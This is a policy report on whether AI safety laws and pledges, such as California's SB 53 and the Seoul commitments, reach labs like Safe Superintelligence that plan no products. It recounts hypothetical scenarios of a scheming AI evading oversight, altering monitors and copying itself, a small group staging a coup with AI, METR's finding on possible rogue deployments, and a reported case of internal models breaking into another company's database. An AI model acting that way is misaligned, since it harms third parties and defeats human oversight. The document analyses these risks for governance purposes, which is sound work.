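# AI labs that plan no products, and whether safety commitments reach them

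## How safety commitments are triggered, and what changes when a lab releases nothing

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, these companies have signed pledges to governments and published their own safety policies, and legislators in the European Union and several US states have added legal duties. Most of these commitments take effect when a developer makes a model available to someone outside the company. Many texts call this step deployment, but "external release" is clearer because companies also use models internally.

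A few labs plan to release nothing externally for years, or ever. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab, which means it aims directly at superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and plans no products along the way. A duty that starts at release may never apply to such a lab, however powerful the systems it trains and uses. Some duties start earlier, and whether they bind a company with no customers or revenue depends on their wording.

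### From training run to release

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm uses vast amounts of text and other data to adjust the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, until the model predicts such data well. The size of a training run is usually measured by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use. A model can therefore become much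 more capable long after pretraining ends.

The next step is testing for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping with biological weapons. Internal use often begins around the same time. Employees have the model write code, run experiments or generate training data for its successor, and this can go on for a long time before anyone outside the lab sees the model. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. External release comes last, through an app, a paid interface or a download.

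The usual duties apply at release or just before it. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new model available to a third party, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies also tend to publish their system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, when they release the model. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Tougher proposals can keep the same timing. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would create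 a full licensing regime, requiring government approval before a developer could release a model.

There are exceptions. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a deadline that isn't tied to any model's launch.

### Coverage test, trigger, and what is owed to whom

Pledges, company frameworks and laws differ in which developers they apply to, what event makes a duty start, and what the developer must then do or hand over, and for whom. The rule that decides which developers are covered is the coverage test, which may depend on a signature, computing power, revenue or spending. The event that makes the duty start is the trigger.

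SB 53 shows why the question of which developers a rule covers should be kept separate from the question of what triggers it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its provisions concern "large frontier developers". Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes these as developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Legislators first set that figure at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the design choices California still faces as it implements the law.

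| Commitment | Coverage test | Trigger | What is owed, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | A model above 10^26 operations | Making a new model available to a third party | A report on the developer's website, for the public |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | A confidential summary, for California's Office of Emergency Services |
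| CAISI testing | A voluntary agreement | An approaching public release | Access to the model, for the Commerce Department |

The SB 53 requirements in the table don't apply to a lab without products, but for different reasons. Such a lab may have a model large enough for the transparency report, but the report is only required when the model is released. The quarterly summary is due every three months regardless of releases, but the revenue test excludes the lab. Amending only one of these rules would leave the other gap open.

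### Why the stages before release matter

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing just before release is poorly suited to powerful AI. Such testing makes sense for products that mainly endanger the buyer, or for models whose main danger is misuse by a malicious customer. But thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it. The model itself may also pursue goals its developers did not intend, during training or in-house use, when a test just before release would come too late.

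METR adds that a company can end the risks from public access by withdrawing a model, and the risks from internal use by stopping that use, but it cannot undo training in the same way. Once the weights exist, somebody may steal them, even if no one inside the company ever runs the model again.

METR grants that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers, and is probably necessary. A lab that releases nothing avoids that whole class of harm. This is the best argument for leaving such a lab alone, but it does not cover theft, misuse by insiders or loss of control.

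In-house systems also differ from public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which are designed to comply with any request. Staff may give a system access to private code, or permission to start training runs, which no customer would get. In-house systems can also cause harm outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models in an internal test had broken into another company's database. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such harm to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers.

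Stix and colleagues work out two scenarios of this kind in detail. One is loss of control through automated AI research. A company sets a capable system to work on building its successor, then puts the successor in the same job, and so on around the loop. The primer offers a rough calculation of the speed. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that after t years efficiency is

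E(t) = E₀ × 3^t.

If AI researchers raise the yearly factor to nine, the formula becomes E(t) = E₀ × 9^t, and a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes only as long as 9^t needs to reach 3. That gives t = ½, or six months. (The primer calls this tripling the rate of progress, which is loose. Going from 3 to 9 doubles the exponential growth rate; a true tripling would mean a factor of 27 and cut the year to four months.)

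Speed alone leaves less time to check each new system. The danger grows if one of the systems is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In the primer's example, a system has the broad task of improving AI research. It first cuts training costs, which pleases its developers, and they give it more autonomy and computing power. When ethics reviews and human objections then slow the work, the system quietly gets around them, and training rewards each successful workaround. Over many rounds, it may learn to seek resources and avoid oversight habitually, and it may be able to alter the monitoring software or make hidden copies of itself before anyone notices.

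In the other scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to an obedient AI system that outperforms experts at persuasion, strategy and cyber operations. They use it to accumulate power, in the extreme case to carry out a coup. Traditional coups need many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk. Stix and colleagues think outsiders could miss the build-up entirely, because rapid progress might come from better software, without the large hardware purchases that have so far revealed such efforts.

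Both scenarios are hypothetical. According to the primer, the public had no evidence about what permissions internal systems held, and companies could not yet fully automate AI research. The calculation depends heavily on whether software can keep improving at that pace without a matching growth in computing power for experiments. If it cannot, progress would be slower and easier to see from outside.

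The evidence on loss of control has since grown, though. According to Transformer, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies it examined plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them very robust against countermeasures. For now, the scenario of a few people seizing power rests on reasoning about incentives and access.

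### What outsiders learn from a release

Once a model is public, its developer no longer controls what people find out about it. Users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors run comparisons. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use generates no such signals, so information comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it. Transformer describes a case in which OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model's misbehaviour at least ten weeks after it happened.

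These signals supplement safety testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. When a product is public, a very large and varied group of users soon shows how it behaves in practice. Only staff use an in-house model, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to discover many of its faults through failures in daily work. They also think a company has weaker incentives to invest in safeguards for internal systems, because customers won't judge the company by those systems.

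Researchers disagree about what counts as an internal system. Stix and colleagues mean a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. They cite Anthropic's Mythos, which staff used widely in the later stages of its development. The difference matters for companies with products, but the two definitions cover nearly the same models at a lab that has none.

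Outsiders can assess a lab's models without a release. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. It assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to recur periodically, whether or not a launch was due. But participation was voluntary, and any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. All four companies also offered AI to the public, and a lab with no customers to reassure has one less reason to volunteer.

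Kwon and Casper examined four regulatory frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that all four share an assumption from product regulation, that a company first develops a product and then deploys it, and that this assumption leaves three gaps.

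It is often unclear whether internal use triggers any duty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act come closest to an explicit trigger. They require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to hours of use, the number of connected tools or how far the company relies on the output. A straight-shot lab can describe nearly everything it does as research, even when its model is writing the code for the next one.

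A one-off assessment can become outdated when a system keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, adding tools and workflows. By March it may be substantially more capable, yet no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under criteria the company wrote itself. Developers with customers freeze a version from time to time because customers want stability, but a lab without customers has no such reason to pause and reassess its system.

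An agency normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding information from it. With a lab that releases nothing, the agency lacks the facts it needs to establish this, such as training compute and capabilities. Kwon and Casper note that under the proposed federal law, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of its duties, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it. If the lab never releases anything, only a whistleblower could. New York's registration requirement helps the state learn which large developers exist, but not what systems they run.

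Kwon and Casper analyze legal texts, which courts or regulators may read more broadly than they do. They also concede that rules which reach too far into development could burden legitimate research. Toh (2026) similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

### The test lab

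This section compares commitments by applying each one to the same imaginary company, the test lab. The test lab is in California and is funded entirely by investors. It has no revenue, no affiliate with revenue and no outside users. It has carried out one training run of 2×10^26 FLOP, and its own researchers use the resulting models every day to write code and run experiments.

The test lab's run is deliberately set at twice the 10^26 threshold in several US texts and twenty times the 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act, so the lab cannot escape a rule merely because its run is too small. As long as it sells nothing, it has no revenue and stays below California's $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. None of these figures is an estimate for Safe Superintelligence or any other real company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not define "extensive" use, but daily use by the research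 staff ought to qualify on any ordinary reading, so the test lab's position under those laws will depend on something else.

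## Safe Superintelligence and other labs without products

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the real company that most resembles the test lab. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. It has offices in Palo Alto, California, and Tel Aviv. In its founding statement, SSI described itself as a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders argued that their business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", so they could "scale in peace".

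At the launch Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would do nothing else until it had built that product, and so would stay out of the "competitive rat race", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* He also said that by safety he meant something like nuclear safety rather than "trust and safety", the name internet companies give to content moderation.

### Funding, the Nvidia deal and a rumoured model

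Investors funded this plan from the start. SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 from investors including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, according to its *Updates* (2025). About six months later it raised roughly $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its September valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. The company then had about 20 employees. By July 2025 the Israeli technology site CTech put the total raised at over $3 billion and the valuation at $32 billion.

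After Meta tried and failed to buy SSI, it hired Gross, one of SSI's founders, instead. Gross left on 29 June 2025, Sutskever became chief executive, and Levy became president. Sutskever told staff and investors that SSI had the computing power and the team it needed, and that it knew what to do.

On 27 July 2026, SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a long-term partnership and an Nvidia investment in SSI. According to the announcement, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would increase SSI's computing power "by an order of magnitude". Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia agreed to the deal after what the companies called rare access to SSI's closely guarded research.

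The companies did not disclose the amount. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026) reports that The Economist put it at $5 billion, which brought SSI's total funding to $8 billion. That total is consistent with the $3 billion figure from 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion and notes that SSI had not yet released any notable models or research papers.

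In August 2026, reports emerged that this was about to change. Early that month the investor Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has backed SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model in August, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the developer, but others guessed that it was SSI, partly because his firm is an investor. A day later the Israeli business paper Globes reported that Baker expected a launch by early the following week, and that some experts believed people close to Sutskever were already testing the model.

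SSI nevertheless appears to have released nothing by December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Singh's article, published on 22 October, explains SSI's goals and funding at some length and mentions a product from another start-up, but none from SSI. It would be odd to leave out a launch that an investor had expected two months earlier.

The rumours also raise the question of what counts as a release. Nobody has confirmed whose model Casado used, but if it was SSI's, then at least one person outside the company has used it. Whether a private preview for an investor would trigger a duty such as SB 53's transparency report depends on how the law treats access that developers grant for evaluation.

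### What SSI and its chief executive have promised

SSI does not appear to have published a safety framework. Its website in 2025 contained little besides the founding statement and a page of company news, and neither mentions dangerous-capability tests or thresholds. SSI also does not appear to have joined any pledge by developers. Companies made the best-known pledge, the Seoul commitments, in May 2024, a month before SSI was founded.

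SSI's closest thing to a safety commitment is a sentence in its founding statement, where the company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". In one respect, this suits a lab without products better than many formal commitments do, because it isn't tied to release and so also applies during training and internal use. But SSI has never said publicly how it would measure whether safety is ahead, what it would do if safety fell behind, or who outside the company could ask for evidence. An employee who thought capabilities had overtaken safety could quote the sentence to a manager, but couldn't use it to show that SSI had broken its commitment.

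In July 2026, Sutskever signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The signers warn that automated AI research could make AI systems too capable for anyone to understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that research deliberately. Sutskever added a comment, which also appears in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’ before Altman’s White House meet*. He wrote that the power of future AI will require unprecedented measures such as these, that they can work only internationally, and that carrying them out badly could make things worse.

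His signature doesn't oblige SSI to do anything. The signers make their request to a government and don't commit to slowing down, running tests or disclosing information. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and found that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

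Signers also disagree about what they are asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* reports that Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, would prefer that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

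Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Sutskever signed as an individual, though a chief executive who publicly asks for pacing tools would find it awkward to refuse them later.

The request would have large consequences for a lab like SSI if governments ever acted on it. The signers want to build on existing work to monitor "frontier model releases", and such monitoring would find nothing at SSI. They want to pace automated AI development, which takes place inside companies, so anyone pacing it would need to know about SSI's training runs and the work its models do in-house. So far, investors are the only outsiders known to have seen any of the company's research.

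### The case for building in private

Sutskever was at OpenAI when it turned from a research lab into a product business after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. According to the Wall Street Journal account in JNS, this left him and his team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. A company with products has to keep customers happy, run its old models and respond to rivals' launches, which takes researchers and chips that could otherwise go to safety work.

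A straight-shot lab has no launch date to meet and no customers to lose, so if a test turns up something alarming, the staff can spend six months finding out why. The lab also has no customers who could misuse the model.

The claim of insulation is weaker than it sounds. SSI has no customers, but it has investors, and without revenue it has to go back to them whenever it needs more money. Globes reports an estimate that some of them are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but it doesn't say who made the estimate, so the report deserves little weight on its own. Still, investors have a reason to press for one, because people who buy shares in a company at a $32 billion valuation expect it to earn a great deal one day. Funding rounds can also put pressure on a lab much as launch dates do. Before the Nvidia deal, SSI had to show its work to an outsider and make the case that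 it was worth scaling up.

A lab with no products still faces a second kind of pressure, which is to build superintelligence before its competitors do. SSI's stated plan is to advance capabilities as fast as possible, and several larger companies are trying to reach the same goal. According to the text Sutskever signed in July 2026, each AI company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. He may well see no contradiction, since SSI claimed insulation only from short-term commercial pressures in its founding statement. The pressure to reach superintelligence first is not obviously short-term or commercial, and it matters more for safety.

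### The case against one large step

Sutskever himself has questioned the straight-shot plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in staying out of the daily market competition, but that the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see its effects. He said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He thought even a straight-shot lab would release its superintelligence in steps.

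Sutskever based his reasoning partly on how engineers make things safe. Aeroplanes became safe more because people flew them, some crashed, and engineers found out why than because people thought hard about safety beforehand. Programmers have made Linux more reliable in much the same way. He also thought that people find it hard to imagine a very powerful AI system and will take one seriously only when they see it.

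Internal use can supply some of this experience, but the company had just over 50 employees in August 2026, according to Globes, and they are presumably nearly all technical people with similar jobs and habits. GZERO Media's article raises a related worry about SSI's narrow idea of safety, which is whether a system that reproduces racial bias, makes up answers or deceives its users is still safe. Deception matters for nuclear-style safety too, because a system that deceives users about small things may also deceive its developers about large ones. A wide range of users gives more chances to catch it.

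SSI can learn from what goes wrong with the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly release, but the more its own systems differ from theirs, the less those lessons will help. Sutskever has told associates that he is not using the methods he used at OpenAI and has found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS.

Some of the rumours about the unreleased model make this more pressing. Globes describes a system that keeps updating its weights as it reads, whereas an ordinary model's weights stay fixed after training. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told the paper that constant learning might change such a model in unexpected ways. Much of the coverage was speculation, but if the rumour is right, some faults might show up only after months of varied use. A single safety assessment would also go out of date quickly, a problem that Kwon and Casper describe for internal systems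 that change every day.

Outsiders can check very little of this. JNS relays that SSI discouraged its staff from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles, and that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks wireless signals, before entering the offices. Such secrecy makes theft harder, but a company can keep its weights secure and still publish its safety policy or let an evaluator test its models under a confidentiality agreement, and SSI has announced neither.

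Other developers also have a stake in this. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it describes as a real competitive burden. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals bore the same burden, and it doesn't mention SSI. But the complaint applies most strongly to a lab that publishes nothing. If OpenAI is considering a pause and can't tell whether SSI is three months or three years from superintelligence, it has a reason to keep going.

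The last problem is the size of the final step. A company that releases a stronger model every few months makes many of its mistakes with systems that can do only limited harm, and can fix them before the next release. A straight-shot lab's first release would be the most capable system it had ever built. If its alignment method has a flaw that its own tests don't catch, the flaw will appear when the system is best able to exploit it. Gradual release at the end, as Sutskever proposes, would give society some time to adapt, but it would help less if the system was already dangerous inside the lab before release.

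The case for the plan seems strongest in the early years, when models are weak and a product would mostly be a distraction. It gets weaker as the models improve, because there is then more to learn from use and more for outsiders to check. Sutskever's own view has moved in roughly this direction.

### Whether such a lab can cross 10^26 FLOP

A lab without revenue might seem unlikely ever to reach the 10^26 threshold, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose the lab rents H100s, an older Nvidia chip, and each one performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, somewhat under half of its rated peak. Suppose also that a chip costs $2 an hour. Then

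10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours,

and 69 million chip-hours at $2 each come to about $140 million. The speed and the price are assumptions, so it is worth seeing what happens if they are too generous.

| Training run | Cost | Share of the $3 billion raised by mid-2025 | Share of the $8 billion raised by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | $140 million | 5% | 2% |
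| 2×10^26 operations, as at the test lab | $280 million | 9% | 3% |
| 10^26 operations, at half the speed and twice the price | $560 million | 19% | 7% |

Even on the pessimistic assumptions, SSI could pay for the run several times over. The full cost would be higher than the table's figure, because a lab also pays for experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. But none of these would bring the cost anywhere near $8 billion, and SSI could have afforded the basic run out of its first $1 billion.

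Getting enough chips at the same time is harder than paying for them. To finish the run in 90 days, the lab would need about 32,000 H100s running continuously. With a tenth as many, the run would take about two and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. A tenfold increase like the one in the Nvidia deal can therefore make such a run practical. SSI has not said how much computing power it had before the deal, so outsiders can't tell whether it has already done a run this large or when it will.

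SSI might also decide not to. According to 机器之心's summary of the interview with Patel, Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and argued that AI was returning to an age of research. He thought more data and computing power would still bring progress, but hardly the leaps of the past decade. Eliabayev likewise expects SSI to concentrate on lean models that improve over time. If SSI found a method that produced very capable systems with, say, 3×10^25 operations, it could build something more dangerous than today's largest models and stay below the US threshold (though above the EU's). But Sutskever also wants a big computer, and SSI says its research deserves scaling up, so it will probably scale it up.

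If SSI trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it will still be exempt from SB 53's large-developer duties as long as it sells nothing, because those duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold.

### Labs that are early and labs that plan no products

SSI is one of what the press calls neolabs, research-first start-ups founded by well-known AI scientists in the past few years. According to Singh, the Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. If the Economist's total includes the Nvidia investment, SSI alone accounts for about a third of the money.

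Most of these labs probably have no product because they are young. For example, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. When it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation that July, it had nothing to sell and looked much like SSI from the outside. It has since launched Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers customise AI models, and a family of models called Inkling.

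In November 2026, Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion parameters (adjustable weights), according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The launch shows how much a lab can disclose when it releases a model. Thinking Machines published benchmark scores and a list of the model's weaknesses, including problems with requests about mental health and user safety. It also said it would publish the weights only after outside testers finished their safety tests. The public knows none of this information about the models of Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about four times as much money.

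When rules start at release, how much the delay matters depends on what a lab does before then. A start-up that trains a modest model for a year and then sells it spends that year outside the rules, but little is at stake. If a lab plans no products before superintelligence, the same rules would start only after the most dangerous work was over.

Regulators can't easily tell whether a lab plans to release products, and its plans can change without notice. SSI said in 2024 that it would build nothing before superintelligence, its chief executive was reconsidering by late 2025, and one of its investors was promising a model by August 2026. A duty triggered by a large training run would apply to SSI in the same way whichever plan it is following now.

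## Pledges by companies to governments: the White House in 2023, Seoul in 2024, the White House in 2026

AI developers have made three well-known pledges to governments: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the White House accord of September 2026. Each covers only the companies that signed it. The test lab has signed none of them, so none applies to it, however large its training run. SSI appears to have signed none of them either.

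But a lab can sign a voluntary pledge quickly and easily, and a government, an investor or the lab's own staff could press it to do so. How much they would gain depends on what signing would commit the test lab to, and the three texts differ a great deal on that.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

President Biden brought seven companies to the White House in July 2023 to announce the commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), treats safety as a matter of products, asking companies to check that their products are safe "before introducing them to the public".

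The seven companies made eight promises. This table sorts them by trigger and shows what the test lab would owe as a signatory.

| Promise | Trigger | What the test lab would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | A major public release | Nothing |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | None | Membership of a forum for sharing it |
| Security for model weights | Having unreleased weights | Everything in the promise |
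| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | Having a system in scope | A reward scheme, though outsiders have nothing to examine |
| Watermarks or similar marks on AI-made sound and images | A publicly available system | Nothing |
| Public reports on capabilities and limitations | A significant public release | Nothing |
| Research on societal risks | None | Some research |
| AI for problems such as climate change and cancer | None | A general effort |

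The red-teaming promise covers only "all major public releases of new models within scope", although its heading refers to models in general. The companies agreed to pay special attention to certain abilities, including whether a model can copy itself. A model with that ability is dangerous as soon as it runs on the lab's own servers, yet the companies promised to look for it only in models they were about to release. The promise to publish reports, which should include the results of dangerous-capability tests, has the same limit. The test lab could therefore keep both promises without testing a model or publishing a report.

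The promise on model weights explicitly covers unreleased models. Signatories agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and use the weights in a secure environment. The promise would apply to the test lab as soon as it had weights worth stealing. These measures guard against theft and some misuse by employees. They would do much less about a model that pursues its own goals inside the lab, because they are meant to keep the weights from getting out. Signatories also don't have to show anyone that they have taken these measures.

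Companies seem to have neglected their promise to secure model weights more than their other promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did worst on this measure and best on measures such as watermarking. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements quiet, so an outside study may underrate their security. A lab that publishes nothing would be even harder to assess.

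It is also unclear which models are covered. Promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", examples of which include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If that means the frontier of July 2023, the test lab's model is almost certainly above it. If the frontier moves with each better release, the model counts only when it beats the best one on the market, and nobody outside the lab can make that comparison. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the document names no one to decide when that has happened.

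### What the Seoul signatories promised

Ten months later, on the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced a new set of commitments by 16 companies. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers much more of a model's life than the White House commitments do. Signatories agree to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agree to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable if not reduced, and to continue developing the model only if they judge that the remaining risk will stay below those thresholds.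 If no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That promise constrains a straight-shot lab mainly through the word "develop". Because the lab plans no products, it gives up little by promising not to deploy a dangerous model, but promising not to develop one could force it to abandon a training run halfway through.

The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of best practices that repeats the White House promises almost word for word but does not limit them to public releases. Red-teaming, for instance, applies to "frontier AI models and systems", whether or not anyone plans to release them.

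The commitments cover training because they address severe risks from developing models as well as from selling them. The signatories cited "the evolving state of the science" as their reason for leaving the details open. They may change their approach as the science improves, as long as they explain the change publicly. Diplomacy was probably another reason, since sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia would have struggled to agree on a single threshold, and none of them had to sign.

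As a result, each signatory makes nearly all the important decisions itself. It sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It decides when testing during training is appropriate and whether its safeguards are good enough. It can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its risk assessments, so it can choose to involve none.

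### The test lab under the Seoul text

Suppose the test lab had signed before its run of 2×10^26 operations and published a framework with a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it can complete, without help, a project that would take a skilled researcher a month. Halfway through the run, a test shows that the model can do this. The lab must now add safeguards that bring the risk back below the threshold or stop developing the model.

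If the lab had written "a year" instead of "a month", it could carry on. It could also have planned its first test for the end of the run and learned about the problem only after the weights existed. If it did add safeguards, its own staff would decide whether those safeguards were enough.

The promise would still be worth having because the lab would have to publish its threshold, explain how it was chosen and give examples of situations it would find intolerable. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, but they could see that a year was a lax choice and ask the lab to defend it. SSI's promise to keep safety "ahead" includes no number they could challenge.

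Beyond the framework itself, the test lab could keep most things secret. Its investors are paying for unpublished research, so it could describe almost any finding as commercially sensitive. The text partly addresses this with a provision that signatories should share what they can't publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, which for the test lab would be the US government. But this provision too applies only "as appropriate".

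The definition of frontier AI is another weak point. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Unlike a compute threshold, this would include a very capable model that a lab like SSI trained with little computing power. But someone has to compare the models, and only the developer can do that when its model is secret.

### Who joined later, and who published a framework

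Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025): Nvidia, the start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. The UK government dates the last update of its official list to the same day. SSI, founded a month after the Seoul summit, is not among the 20 companies listed, although a start-up could join later, as Magic did.

The signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a week later, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

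According to the most recent count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), twelve companies had published a framework. All twelve were signatories, which left eight of the 20 without one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same figure and adds that the eight include all three Chinese signatories. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the other five as Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR didn't count either as the kind of framework they had promised.

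Publishing a framework is only part of the promise. METR also recorded what each framework contained:

| What METR looked for | Signatories with it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A published framework | 12 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

The last row matters most for a lab without products. Only 40% of the signatories had put in writing the conditions under which they would stop developing a model, although all had promised to stop in the extreme case. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had published frameworks without such conditions.

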